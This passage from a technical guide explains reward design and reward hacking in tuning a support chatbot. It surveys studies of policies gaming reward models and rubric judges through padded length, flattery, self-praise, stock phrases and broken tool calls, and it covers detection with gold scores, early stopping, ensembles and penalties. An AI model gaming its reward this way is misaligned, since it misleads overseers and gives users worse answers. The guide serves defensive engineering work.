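Suppose two replies have the same quality score. One follows company policy, and the other breaks it but rates 2 points higher for tone. The first gains 0.3 for following the policy and the second gains 0.6 for its tone, so tuning favours the reply that breaks the rules. The problem grows as the model gets better at following company policy, because the scores from a 0-or-1 check then vary less. Their standard deviation is 0.4 when 80% of replies pass, but only 0.14 when 98% do.

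The team can fix the problem in this example by dividing each reward by its standard deviation before weighting it. Following company policy is then worth 0.75 (0.3 × 1 / 0.4), and the better tone is worth 0.3. The team can measure the standard deviations once on replies from the starting policy, keep them fixed during the run, and save them with the weights.

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar correction inside the tuning algorithm. Many teams use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which draws several responses to a prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. If a team adds different rewards together first, this normalisation discards information. With two responses and two pass-or-fail rewards, totals of 0 and 1 become −0.71 and 0.71, and so do totals of 0 and 2. A response that passes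 both tests therefore scores no higher than one that passes a single test. GDPO normalises each reward separately before adding them, so passing both scores 1.41.

The researchers compared the two algorithms on a task that combined a format check of 0 or 1 with a correctness score from −3 to 3. Over five runs, GDPO typically scored higher on both. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) applied it to image generation, combining a preference score with a 0-or-1 checklist. Training on either reward alone lowered the other, while training on both with GDPO raised faithfulness to the prompt by 10.5% and the preference score by 3.5%. A drawback of normalising within a group is that if four replies have nearly identical tone ratings, dividing by their tiny spread makes a trivial difference count as much as a large one.

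Even well-scaled weights may not enforce a priority. Liu, Dong and colleagues found that when one goal is much easier than another, the policy tends to optimize the easier one even if its weight is lower. They count the easier reward only when the harder one passes a threshold. The furniture company could count the tone rating only for replies that follow company policy. The conditional reward must not go below zero, or a reply with a negative tone score would avoid the penalty by breaking company policy.

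Multiplying scores is stricter, because a zero on any one of them makes the whole reward zero. *Quality Over Clicks* multiplies a suggested question's scores for answerability, factual accuracy and added information to get its reward. Multiplication suits cases where a response must meet every requirement. But if every response in a group fails one requirement, they all score zero, and the policy learns nothing from their other differences.

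### Running the reward service

The reward model has to handle thousands of requests while the policy trains. *Quality Over Clicks* describes a judge model with 30 billion parameters running on two H20 GPUs. It handled 23.8 requests a second and took 1.15 seconds on average to respond, so about 27 requests were in progress at any moment. It did not slow training, because it scored some responses while the policy was generating others. The service runs only during training, so shoppers never wait for it. At the same rate, the furniture company could score 40,000 replies in 28 minutes.

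Roughly 1,560 requests an hour failed, or 1.8% of the total. If failures were independent, a request and its three retries would all fail about once in ten million times. The developers' fallback reward of 0 therefore matters mainly during an outage, when many requests fail at once.

A reward of 0 for an unscored response may not be neutral, although the developers call it that. Their reward is a product of scores, and if none of them can be negative, 0 is the lowest possible reward. If the other three responses in a group score 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, the average including the 0 is 0.6, and training makes the unscored response less likely even if it was good. Giving it the average of the other three, or leaving it out of the update, would be closer to neutral.

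Leaving responses out is safe only if the failures are unrelated to their content. If very long replies tend to time out, the policy can avoid low scores by writing very long replies, much as Composer avoided penalties by making broken tool calls. The furniture company should log failures by reply length and topic, and pause the run if many requests fail at once.

A service can also return wrong scores without reporting an error, for example if it cuts off long conversations or marks the customer's turns differently than in training. Before each run, the team can send the service 100 stored replies and compare the new scores with those the team recorded when it approved the reward model.

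## How the tuned model exploits its reward model

In the furniture company's first tuning run, replies from step 1,200 scored higher with the reward model than those from step 600, but senior staff liked them less. Practitioners call it reward hacking when a policy earns reward without the quality that the reward should measure. Reward hacking is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes unreliable once people make it a target.

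### From a scoring error to a habit

Suppose the reference model quotes the full warranty text in one reply out of a thousand. The company's 5,000 training pairs contain 10,000 replies, so the reward model has seen about ten of this kind, and its score for them is little better than a guess. Suppose also that the guess is 1 point too high and that all other replies score the same. By the same calculation as in the sofa example, the best policy would quote the warranty this often:

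| β | Share of replies that quote the warranty |
|---|---|
| No tuning | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.7% |
| 0.2 | 13% |
| 0.1 | 96% |

At β = 0.1, an error that affects one reply in a thousand determines almost everything customers read. If the score had instead been 1 point too low, the policy would just have stopped quoting the warranty, which would do little visible harm. Errors therefore don't cancel out, even if the reward model overrates replies as often as it underrates them.

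A real run gets there gradually, with more of the overrated replies in each batch. After enough steps, the reward model is scoring replies that hardly resemble its training pairs. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue that superficial features dominate the score at this stage, partly because making an answer look good is easier than improving it. The reward model's accuracy before tuning is a poor guide here, because the team measured it on replies from the starting policy.

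### Noise, shortcuts and omitted qualities

Scoring errors have several causes, some much more damaging than others. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) separate these causes using an earlier classification of Goodhart effects.

Random noise is the mildest. Suppose a reply's score equals its true quality plus an unrelated error, and both follow bell curves. With everything measured from its average, the expected quality of a reply with a given score is

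$$\text{expected quality} = \text{score} \times \frac{\text{Var(quality)}}{\text{Var(quality)} + \text{Var(error)}}$$

If quality has a variance of 1 and the error a variance of 0.5, two-thirds of a high score is quality and one-third is luck. Best-of-n sampling then gives these averages:

| Replies drawn (*n*) | Score of the chosen reply | Its true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 2.16 | 1.44 |
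| 1,000 | 3.97 | 2.65 |

The gap widens from 0.72 to 1.32, but quality still rises. Noise of this kind makes selection less effective but doesn't make the chosen replies worse, so it can't explain a falling gold reward. That conclusion depends on the bell curves. If a few errors were enormous, heavy selection could choose mostly the replies with those errors.

Learned shortcuts are more harmful. A shortcut is a feature that accompanies quality in the training pairs without causing it. For instance, if informative replies tend to be longer, the reward model may learn to reward length, and the policy can then raise its score by adding words without adding information.

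A shortcut can also stop working outside the range that annotators saw. Suppose they compared replies of 40 to 120 words, and the longer one was usually better. The reward model may then score a 300-word reply even higher, although no annotator judged one that long. Gao and colleagues expect such failures to account for most of the fall in gold reward. They mention other experiments in which tuned policies wrote very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. Tone, or a habit such as the farewells of Meta's chatbot, can mislead a reward model in the same way.

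Finally, the reward may leave out a quality. If annotators never check whether a promised collection slot exists, their labels won't train the reward model to mark down an invented one. Cursor's reward similarly ignored the time that programmers lost to needless questions. More labels of the same kind reduce noise, but they still won't cover a quality that nobody judges. Gao and colleagues cite a 2020 theoretical result by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell that, under certain conditions, optimizing an incomplete reward can cause an unlimited loss of true quality, whichever method the team uses.

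### Measuring the rise and fall

Tracing over-optimization requires the gold reward at many points in many runs, and buying that many human judgements was too expensive. Instead of people, Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from Ouyang and colleagues' project as the source of the gold reward. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher. The researchers trained reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these labels. They then optimized against each of these models, using best-of-n sampling and PPO, and recorded both its reward and the gold reward.

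The proxy reward kept rising. The gold reward rose, levelled off and fell, and it followed a simple curve in *d*, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The constant *a* sets how steeply the gold reward rises at first, and *b* sets how strongly over-optimization lowers it. Both depend on the reward model and the optimization method. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for *n* up to 1,000, and it held when they tested it on new results up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula fails very close to the start, where its slope approaches infinity.

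For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so a team can draw the whole curve by hand. With the invented values *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.2:

| *n* | KL divergence | *d* | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.24 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

The peak lies at *d* = *a*/(2*b*) = 2.5, which corresponds to *n* of about 1,400. Sixteen replies give 79% of the largest possible gain and a hundred give 94%, so a team paying for every reply would stop long before the peak. A better reward model, with *b* cut by a fifth to 0.16, raises the maximum to 1.56 and moves the peak to an *n* of about 47,000.

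In the experiment, *b* fell steadily with the logarithm of the reward model's size. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Collecting four times as many comparisons brought a clear improvement, but going over the same data four times made no difference. The researchers warn that some of their other, internal results contradict the finding that the threshold is the same for large and small models, so a team with 1,500 pairs should test its reward model rather than rely on the 2,000 figure.

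A policy with 6 billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from tuning, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence from the starting policy. Adding a KL penalty did not raise the gold reward at any given KL divergence, so the penalty worked like stopping early. Gao and colleagues caution that the penalty result may depend heavily on training settings.

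PPO also moved much further in KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement. Training can change a policy in ways unrelated to the reward, and those changes add to the divergence. A KL limit that suits one method therefore doesn't carry over to another. The two methods looked more alike when compared at equal proxy reward, though PPO eventually reached a higher peak.

The reinforcement learning curve gives a rough estimate of how much fresh labels would raise the gold reward. If a team covers the distance *d* in *k* equal rounds and trains a new reward model for each, the final gold reward increases by *b* · *d* · log *k* under the formula. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.5, the gold reward from a single round peaks at 1.36, where *d* is 2.7, and splitting that distance into two rounds would add 0.94. The estimate assumes that *a* and *b* stay the same in every round and that the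 distances add up. The researchers tested neither assumption.

### How far more labels help

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* the KL budget, meaning the largest divergence from the starting policy that the team allows, the attainable gain in gold reward grows in proportion to

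$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

The square root of a logarithm appears because the best of *m* random draws from a bell curve lies about √(2 log *m*) standard deviations above the average when *m* is large. A policy with a KL budget of *K* can do roughly as well as picking the best of e^K responses. *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* different responses, so a team can't use the labels to identify anything better than the best of those. The gain therefore depends on the smaller of e^K and 2*M*.

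Aouad and colleagues prove an upper limit of this form and show that some policy comes within a constant factor of it. The proof assumes that the gold rewards of different responses are independent and follow a bell curve, and that the team chooses its pairs without knowing anything about those rewards. It does not cover a team that deliberately labels pairs like the ones its reward model gets wrong, as *Skywork-Reward-V2* did, and such a team may do better.

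To test the formula, the researchers had a 70-billion-parameter reward model label 300,000 pairs, 300 for each of 1,000 prompts. They trained proxy reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these pairs. They then drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, applied best-of-n sampling at many values of *n*, and recorded the highest average gold reward each proxy achieved. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √log *M* explained 99.2% of the variation in those peaks, compared with 80.3% for a curve in √*M* and 57.1% for a straight line in *M*.

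If data is the limit, collecting ten times as many comparisons, 300,000 instead of 30,000, multiplies the attainable gain by √(12.6/10.3), or 1.11, an increase of 11%. For the furniture company, doubling its 5,000 pairs would add about 4%. If the KL budget is the limit, extra labels add nothing until the team lets the policy move further from the starting model.

The 11% is softer than it looks:

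- A plain logarithm fitted the smallest proxy almost as well, explaining 99.0% of the variation. Under that rule, the same tenfold increase would add 22%. The square root did fit significantly better for the two larger proxies when the labels contained no noise.
- The full formula replaces *M* by *pM*, where *p* is the share of all responses that could answer a given prompt. If *p* is 1%, the effective numbers are 300 and 3,000, and the gain is 18%.
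- The researchers added data by adding prompts, each with 300 pairs. A product team usually has one or two pairs per prompt, and its curve could look different.

In all these versions, returns diminish quickly, so budgeting for labels as if returns were linear would be a mistake. They also imply that a team should loosen its KL limit only slightly as data grows, since ten times as many comparisons raise log *M* by only 2.3. However, the company should not set its limit for PPO to log 5,000, or 8.5, because much of the divergence in reinforcement learning comes from changes that do not increase reward.

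### When the gold reward is itself a model

Both experiments measured how well small reward models imitate a large one. They cannot detect a fault that the small models share with the large one, because such a fault counts as quality.

If the people who labelled data for the gold model liked flattery, as the participants in Cheng and colleagues' study did, the gold model would score flattering answers highly, the proxy would learn to do the same, and a policy that turned sycophantic would appear to improve on both measures. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this gap between labels and what people actually want, giving the example of a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. They also note that reward models tend to make similar mistakes, so a proxy would agree more closely with the gold model than with real users. Both problems suggest that over-optimization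 starts earlier in a product than these curves imply.

The 2022 experiment also used labels without noise, whereas the furniture company's annotators disagree on a quarter of pairs. Aouad and colleagues repeated their test with random errors that changed 33.6% of the labels, and the formula still explained about 95% to 96% of the variation. But they did not use human preferences, and they selected among responses from an unchanged policy instead of training a new one. In the four prompts examined, the gold rewards were also visibly lopsided rather than bell-shaped, so the formula seems to hold even when its assumptions are violated to some extent.

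Gao and colleagues judged that the models of 2022 were too weak to manipulate a reward on purpose, and warned that their curves might not hold for models that could. A team can expect the gold reward to rise, peak and fall, but has to find its own peak by having people judge the model's outputs.

### Over-optimization without a reward model

With direct preference optimization (DPO), the gold reward still rises and then falls, even though there is no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, with seven values of β for each method. For the gold reward, GPT-4 judged whether the model's summary was better than the one in the dataset.

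For all three methods, the win rate rose with KL divergence and then fell. When β was small and the policy could move far, the best checkpoint often came after a quarter of a pass through the data. The smallest model deteriorated almost at once. The largest model showed little or no decline with IPO, which aims for a fixed margin between the two responses instead of pushing them ever further apart. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning curve fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. A quadratic in *d* fitted about equally well, so the result is stronger evidence that the win rate rises and then falls than it is for the exact formula.

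The cause lies in what the loss leaves open. It depends only on how the probabilities of two compared responses have changed relative to each other, and the labels cover a tiny fraction of all possible responses. Suppose the reference model writes reply A 40% of the time, B 40% and C 20%. One annotator preferred A to B, another preferred B to A, and nobody compared C with anything. The DPO loss is lowest when A and B have changed by the same factor:

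| Policy | Reply A | Reply B | Reply C | Loss per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0.69 |
| Another policy | 1% | 1% | 98% | 0.69 |

The labels give no reason to prefer the first policy to the second, even if C is nonsense. In a small artificial task, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found that all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences absent from the training data.

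The team also loses its usual warning signs, because in these experiments neither the training loss nor the accuracy on preference pairs was clearly related to the win rate among models of the same size. Length was a shortcut here too, especially for the weaker models. Correcting for length changed the shape of the curve, but the decline remained and may have become worse. A team that uses DPO to avoid reward hacking therefore needs a gold reward as much as any other team does, and should test several checkpoints from the first pass.

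### Judge models that give credit too easily

A rubric specifies exactly what a judge model should look for, which should leave less room for shortcuts. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* examines how much room remains, using policies that Scale AI, a data company, trained on medical and science questions. Scale AI trained one version of the main policy, which had 7 billion parameters, against a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another against a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three frontier models from different companies, none of them used in training, applied the same rubrics as a reference panel.

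With the weak judge, the training reward climbed until the end. On medical questions, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then stopped improving. Every 25 steps, the researchers also took the criteria that the judge had newly credited and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three panel members rejected:

| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
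| Weak | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| Strong | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise with the weak judge on medical questions, so using a more capable policy did not prevent the problem.

Part of the rise may come from how it is counted. Once a policy has learned the criteria it can meet, more of the new credits will come from random changes in the judge's verdicts. But the weak judge's medical policy also declined on HealthBench, which was not used in training. Its score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of the gain. The strong judge's policy reached 0.319 and stayed close to it.

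The researchers had a language model sort 53,447 wrong credits by cause. The categories apply equally well to a support rubric:

| What the judge did | Share | Example at the furniture company |
|---|---|---|
| Credited part of a requirement | 36.0% | The criterion asks for the deadline and the collection fee, and the reply gives only the deadline |
| Credited something unstated | 34.6% | The criterion asks for the reason for a refusal, and the reply just refuses |
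| Credited a related point | 29.4% | The criterion asks for the length of the warranty, and the reply discusses the warranty in general |

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong judge, but the mix of errors was nearly the same for both judges and throughout training. The panel also makes mistakes. On separate responses that medical and science experts had graded, the strong judge agreed with the experts about as well as the panel did, so when the strong judge and the panel disagree, it is unclear which is right.

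### Which biases a policy finds first

In an ordinary run, a judge's biases are unknown and mixed together. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately added a known bias in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. A judge model scored each response against a rubric, and a second judge added 0.5 to the reward if the response had a chosen feature. The features were certain words, a tone of good wishes, praise for the response itself, and a fixed format. The score without the bonus served as the gold reward.

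The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter policy with each feature on two tasks, following instructions and answering health questions. In six of the eight runs, the proxy reward kept climbing while the gold reward stalled or fell. They dated the start of hacking to the point where the two rewards had clearly separated and the feature was common among high-scoring responses. It came anywhere from step 68 to step 478:

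| Task | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Start of hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Tone | 1.02 | Step 68 |
| Health | Words | 0.91 | Step 91 |
| Instructions | Words | 1.09 | Step 116 |
| Instructions | Format | 0.86 | Step 301 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | Step 460 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | Step 478 |

The odds ratio covers the first 60 steps, before any hacking. A value above 1 means the feature was more common in successful responses than in unsuccessful ones. Features with a high ratio took over sooner, probably because training that reinforced successful responses also reinforced the features in them. The farewells at Meta fit this explanation, since they already tended to appear in messages that users liked. But the evidence comes from only six runs, and a feature's rarity may matter as much as its link with success. The researchers suggest that the other two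 runs showed no hacking because their features were rare.

After that, a habit spread more slowly if it was harder for the policy to produce. When the researchers asked the untuned policy to produce each feature, it succeeded at least 95% of the time for words, tone and self-praise but only 66% of the time for the format, which also spread the most slowly. Changing the bonus to 0.3 or 1.0 did not alter either pattern.

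Hacking reduced the policies' real ability. On IFBench, a test of instruction following, the untuned policy scored 31.7 and the one trained without a bonus scored 33.3. The three that had learned to exploit a bonus scored between 23.7 and 27.3, so tuning made them worse at this test. On HealthBench, the untuned policy scored 42.8, the one trained without a bonus scored 47.4, and the exploiting ones scored between 36.1 and 44.4.

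Another benchmark, Arena-Hard, did not show some of the damage. It uses a language model to compare pairs of answers, and the self-praising policy from the instruction task scored 10.5 on it, against 8.5 for its counterpart without a bonus. Wang, Hao and colleagues suspect that the evaluator favored the same habits. Their gold reward also comes from a judge model, and a single bonus of 0.5 is cruder than the many small biases of a real judge. The order in which habits appeared is likely to generalize better than the step numbers.

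### What the rubric leaves out

A judge that applies the rubric perfectly can still reward worse answers if the rubric is incomplete. For the medical policy trained with the strong judge, the Scale AI researchers asked the reference panel to compare its answers with those of the untuned model. With the rubric in hand, the panel preferred the tuned policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same three models preferred the untuned one on 78.4%. Their ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, explain the reversal:

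| Quality | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting. Less than 9% rewarded correctness or avoiding a fault. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could go wrong. During training, the share of presence criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while its results on the other criteria fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800 and contained more incorrect claims.

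The judges' instructions partly explain the size of the reversal. Without the rubric, the judges had to rate conciseness separately and score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. The researchers also call their explanation correlational, since they did not retrain the policy with a more balanced rubric. But all three judges reported a drop in factual correctness, which is hard to attribute to taste.

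The same policy had improved on HealthBench. But HealthBench also grades with rubrics, and about three-quarters of their weight rewards responses for including particular content, so it can miss the same problems as the training reward. A team that trains on one rubric and evaluates with another of the same type may miss the problem entirely.

The furniture company's rubric for the sofa example is less one-sided, because half of its weight goes to avoiding a forbidden promise. But it has no criterion for length or for options that don't apply to the customer, so a reply could earn full marks and still be as long and irrelevant as the ones senior staff disliked at step 1,200.

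## Detecting and limiting exploitation during a training run

In the furniture company's first tuning run, nobody knew the later checkpoint was worse than the earlier one until senior staff compared them. The second run uses the reward model trained under the 45-day return rule. This time the team wants to detect exploitation during training and make it less likely from the start.

### What to log

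The team sets aside 400 customer messages that never enter training. At regular intervals it saves a checkpoint, generates a reply to each message and records these measures:

| Measure | How to get it | What suggests trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward | Average score on the 400 replies | It keeps rising while the gold score stalls |
| Gold score | Verdicts of staff or a stronger judge model on the same replies | It falls at several checks in a row |
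| KL divergence | The training software usually reports it | It jumps between two checks |
| Length | Average words, and the share of replies cut off at the limit | It drifts steadily in either direction |
| Refusals and transfers to staff | Share of replies | It changes although the messages are the same |
| Repeated phrases | Share of replies containing each four-word phrase | A phrase becomes several times more common |
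| Product-specific rates | Refunds promised, collection slots offered, ratings requested | They exceed what the order records justify |

Most of these cost almost nothing, so the team can record them often, but the gold score is expensive. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured it every 20 steps with a judge model from a different company than the training judge, at 20 times the price per token. Suppose the furniture company also uses a judge model, which scores 40,000 replies during training. Six gold checks need 2,400 verdicts, which at 20 times the price cost as much as 48,000 training verdicts. A small team might therefore check the gold score six times in a run and save a checkpoint each time.

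The phrase count should cover every phrase, ranked by how much its share has grown since the start of the run. Searching the output of Meta's chatbot for "bye" would have helped only someone who already suspected a problem with farewells.

Someone who knows customer support also has to read replies. An engineer can see that a reply is repetitive but may not know that it offers a collection slot on a day when no van runs. At each gold check, a support lead could read ten random replies, the ten with the highest proxy reward, and the ten on which the proxy and gold scores disagree most.

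A language model can help read a run's responses but is less reliable at identifying when a problem began. Wang, Hao and colleagues planted a known bias in the reward, then gave general-purpose coding agents the responses, rubrics and proxy scores from each run. The agents often recognised that hacking had occurred, but their estimates of when it began varied widely. Sometimes they reacted early to a superficial cue, and sometimes they chose a point after the hacking had taken over. An agent built for the task did better.

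### Why diverging curves are informative

The gold judge is also imperfect, so the team might wonder whether a falling gold score means anything. Suppose that at every checkpoint the gold judge's score equals true quality plus a constant error *b*, and the proxy's score equals true quality plus a constant error *c*. When the team subtracts the score at one checkpoint from the score at the next, the constants cancel:

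$$\text{gold}_2 - \text{gold}_1 = \text{quality}_2 - \text{quality}_1 = \text{proxy}_2 - \text{proxy}_1$$

A judge that is always 10 points too generous still measures change correctly. If one curve rises and the other falls, at least one judge's errors must have changed as the policy changed. The gap at a single checkpoint is much less informative, because *b* and *c* may differ.

Yang, Guo and colleagues saw this pattern in an 8-billion-parameter policy trained on medical rubrics and tested on a different set of medical questions. On the test questions, the gold score and the training judge's score both rose at first. Around step 240, the gold score peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while the judge's score climbed to 72%. The gap between them grew from 29 to 44 percentage points.

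A team cannot tell from divergence alone which judge changed. If the gold judge penalizes long replies, its score will fall as replies get longer, even if customers need the extra detail. Yang, Guo and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and looked for other evidence. They found that the training judge's errors were almost all in one direction, and that late responses consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists. A product team can ask people to compare replies from the gold score's peak with the latest ones. Exploitation is harder to notice when both judges reward the same bad habit, because both scores keep rising.

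### Choosing a checkpoint from the log

Here is an invented log of the furniture company's second run. The run starts from the version in service, and the gold score is the share of comparisons a checkpoint wins against that version. The last column tracks the use of "we'll make this right", the phrase whose use grew most.

| Step | Proxy reward | Gold score | KL divergence | Words | Passed to staff | Phrase |
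|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 50% | 0 | 85 | 9% | 2% |
| 200 | 0.4 | 54% | 1 | 87 | 9% | 2% |
| 400 | 0.8 | 60% | 4 | 91 | 9% | 4% |
| 600 | 1.1 | 61% | 9 | 98 | 8% | 9% |
| 800 | 1.4 | 58% | 16 | 117 | 6% | 24% |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 54% | 25 | 139 | 4% | 41% |
| 1,200 | 1.7 | 51% | 36 | 156 | 3% | 55% |

Step 1,200 has the highest proxy reward but is barely better than the version already in service. Step 600 has the highest gold score, but its one-point lead over step 400 is well within the margin of error, which is about ±5 points with 400 comparisons. The phrase became more than twice as common between steps 400 and 600. The support lead reads the replies from step 600 and finds that several promise a solution to customers who are not entitled to one. The team therefore keeps step 400.

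The KL column would not have shown whether the policy was exploiting the reward model. KL quadruples whenever the number of steps doubles, which is roughly what Gao and colleagues saw in ordinary runs without a KL penalty. The falling share of conversations passed to staff could also look like progress to someone who had not read the replies.

The team should then measure the chosen checkpoint again on new messages, because the highest of several noisy scores usually overstates the true win rate. If six checkpoints all had a true win rate of 58% and independent errors, the highest measured score would average about 61%.

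The log could also have been used to end the run early. *EvalStop* (2026) tests a rule for platforms that run many tuning jobs. The rule stops a job after a set number of consecutive falls in its evaluation score and keeps its best checkpoint. It caught 99% of the jobs that were reward hacking and stopped 1.5% of the healthy ones. Stopping every job at the same fraction of its planned length produced false alarms for 65% of healthy jobs. A detector that waited for the training loss to level off caught only 38% of hacking jobs.

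Two falls in a row are weak evidence that quality has fallen. If quality is constant and the errors are independent, three scores have a one-in-six chance of being in descending order, and four scores have a one-in-24 chance. More test messages do not change those odds, so the furniture company could also require the total fall to exceed the margin of error. From step 600 to step 1,000 the score drops by 7 points, which is about the margin for a difference between two such scores, so the team could pause there and ask staff to compare the two checkpoints.

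### The KL penalty and early stopping

The KL penalty discourages good changes as well as bad ones. In the 2022 experiment by Gao and colleagues, it worked like early stopping and did not improve the gold reward at a given KL divergence. It did raise the proxy reward at a given divergence, which widened the gap between the two rewards.

The penalty is also much weaker against common behaviours than against rare ones. The penalty for making a behaviour universal is β times the logarithm of one divided by the share of replies that showed it at the start. At β = 0.1, a phrase that starts in one reply in a thousand must add 0.69 points of reward to offset the penalty for using it everywhere, while a phrase that starts in half of all replies must add only 0.07.

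A strong enough penalty prevents over-optimization, but it also limits how much the policy improves. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, had to raise the penalty coefficient β to 0.2 to prevent over-optimization with a single reward model, and the policy improved noticeably less. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, saw the gold reward collapse at β = 0.001. These values do not carry over to other reward models, because the effect of β depends on how widely a model's scores vary.

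Early stopping needs only saved checkpoints and a gold score. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) stopped a run when a detector found signs of reward hacking. With GPT-4 as the evaluator, the resulting policy beat both an unprotected policy and one trained with a KL penalty. However, stopping ends training for every type of request at once, so if replies about refunds get worse after step 400 while replies about deliveries are still improving, the team loses any further improvement on deliveries.

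### Ensembles of reward models

An ensemble scores each response with several reward models, on the assumption that they make different mistakes. Suppose four of five reward models give reply A scores of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, and the fifth wrongly gives it 3.0. All five give reply B a score of 1.2. Coste and colleagues compared three ways of combining such scores:

| Rule | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|
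| Average | 1.40 | 1.20 |
| Lowest score | 0.90 | 1.20 |
| Average minus half the variance | 1.08 | 1.20 |

With averaging, one faulty model determines the result, while the other two rules score reply B higher. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds, and deliberately made 25% of the labels wrong. In best-of-n sampling, the ensembles raised the final gold reward by up to about 75% over a single reward model, and the two cautious rules showed no over-optimization. With PPO, those rules also needed a small KL penalty (β = 0.01) to prevent it.

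Reward models trained from the same starting model tend to make the same mistakes. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five models from scratch that differed only in their random seeds, then trained five reward models from each. The reward models' accuracy on ordinary test pairs varied by less than a percentage point, but two from different pretraining runs scored different responses highest out of the same 16 more than half the time. Ensembles that mixed pretraining runs worked better than ensembles from a single run, but took much more compute to build.

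Even in the mixed ensembles, members shared faults. Policies tuned for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, and those tuned for summary quality wrote ones that were too long. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains this mathematically: adding members removes independent errors, but the policy then converges on whatever bias the members share. Disagreement between members is also an unreliable warning. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites earlier work in which an ensemble's uncertainty was only weakly related to its actual errors.

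A team that uses the lowest score from several reward models must first put the models on a common scale, since each can add its own constant to every score for a prompt. Eisenstein and colleagues did this by adding a term to the training loss that pushes the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero. An option that takes less compute is to train one extra reward model from a different starting model and leave its scores out of the reward. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models agreed less and less about the policy's responses as tuning went on, especially with a weak KL penalty, so falling agreement with the extra model is a useful warning to log.

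### Length penalties, reward weights and constraints

A length penalty subtracts reward for words beyond a limit. It needs almost no extra resources and suits a reward model with a measured bias towards length. If the furniture company's reward model adds 0.3 points for 50 words of padding, a penalty of 0.006 points a word cancels the advantage. The penalty also discourages necessary detail, so the team should set separate limits for simple questions and complicated returns. It won't discourage the phrase in the log, which is only four words long. The team can also reduce the bias at its source. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) did this by giving less weight to preference pairs whose predicted winner depended on surface features.

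When the suspect reward is one of several, the team can train the policy with different weights on that reward and compare the results. The comparison needs more than two weights, as the three variants that Han and colleagues trained at Meta show. For each extra percentage point of hearts, raising the weight from 0.1 to 0.3 reduced helpfulness by about a third more than raising it from 0 to 0.1. Almost all of the rise in safety violations came with the increase from 0 to 0.1.

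Each variant took roughly 6,000 to 12,000 processor-hours. A sweep also shows only how much of a flawed reward is tolerable, and even Meta's moderate variant overused farewells.

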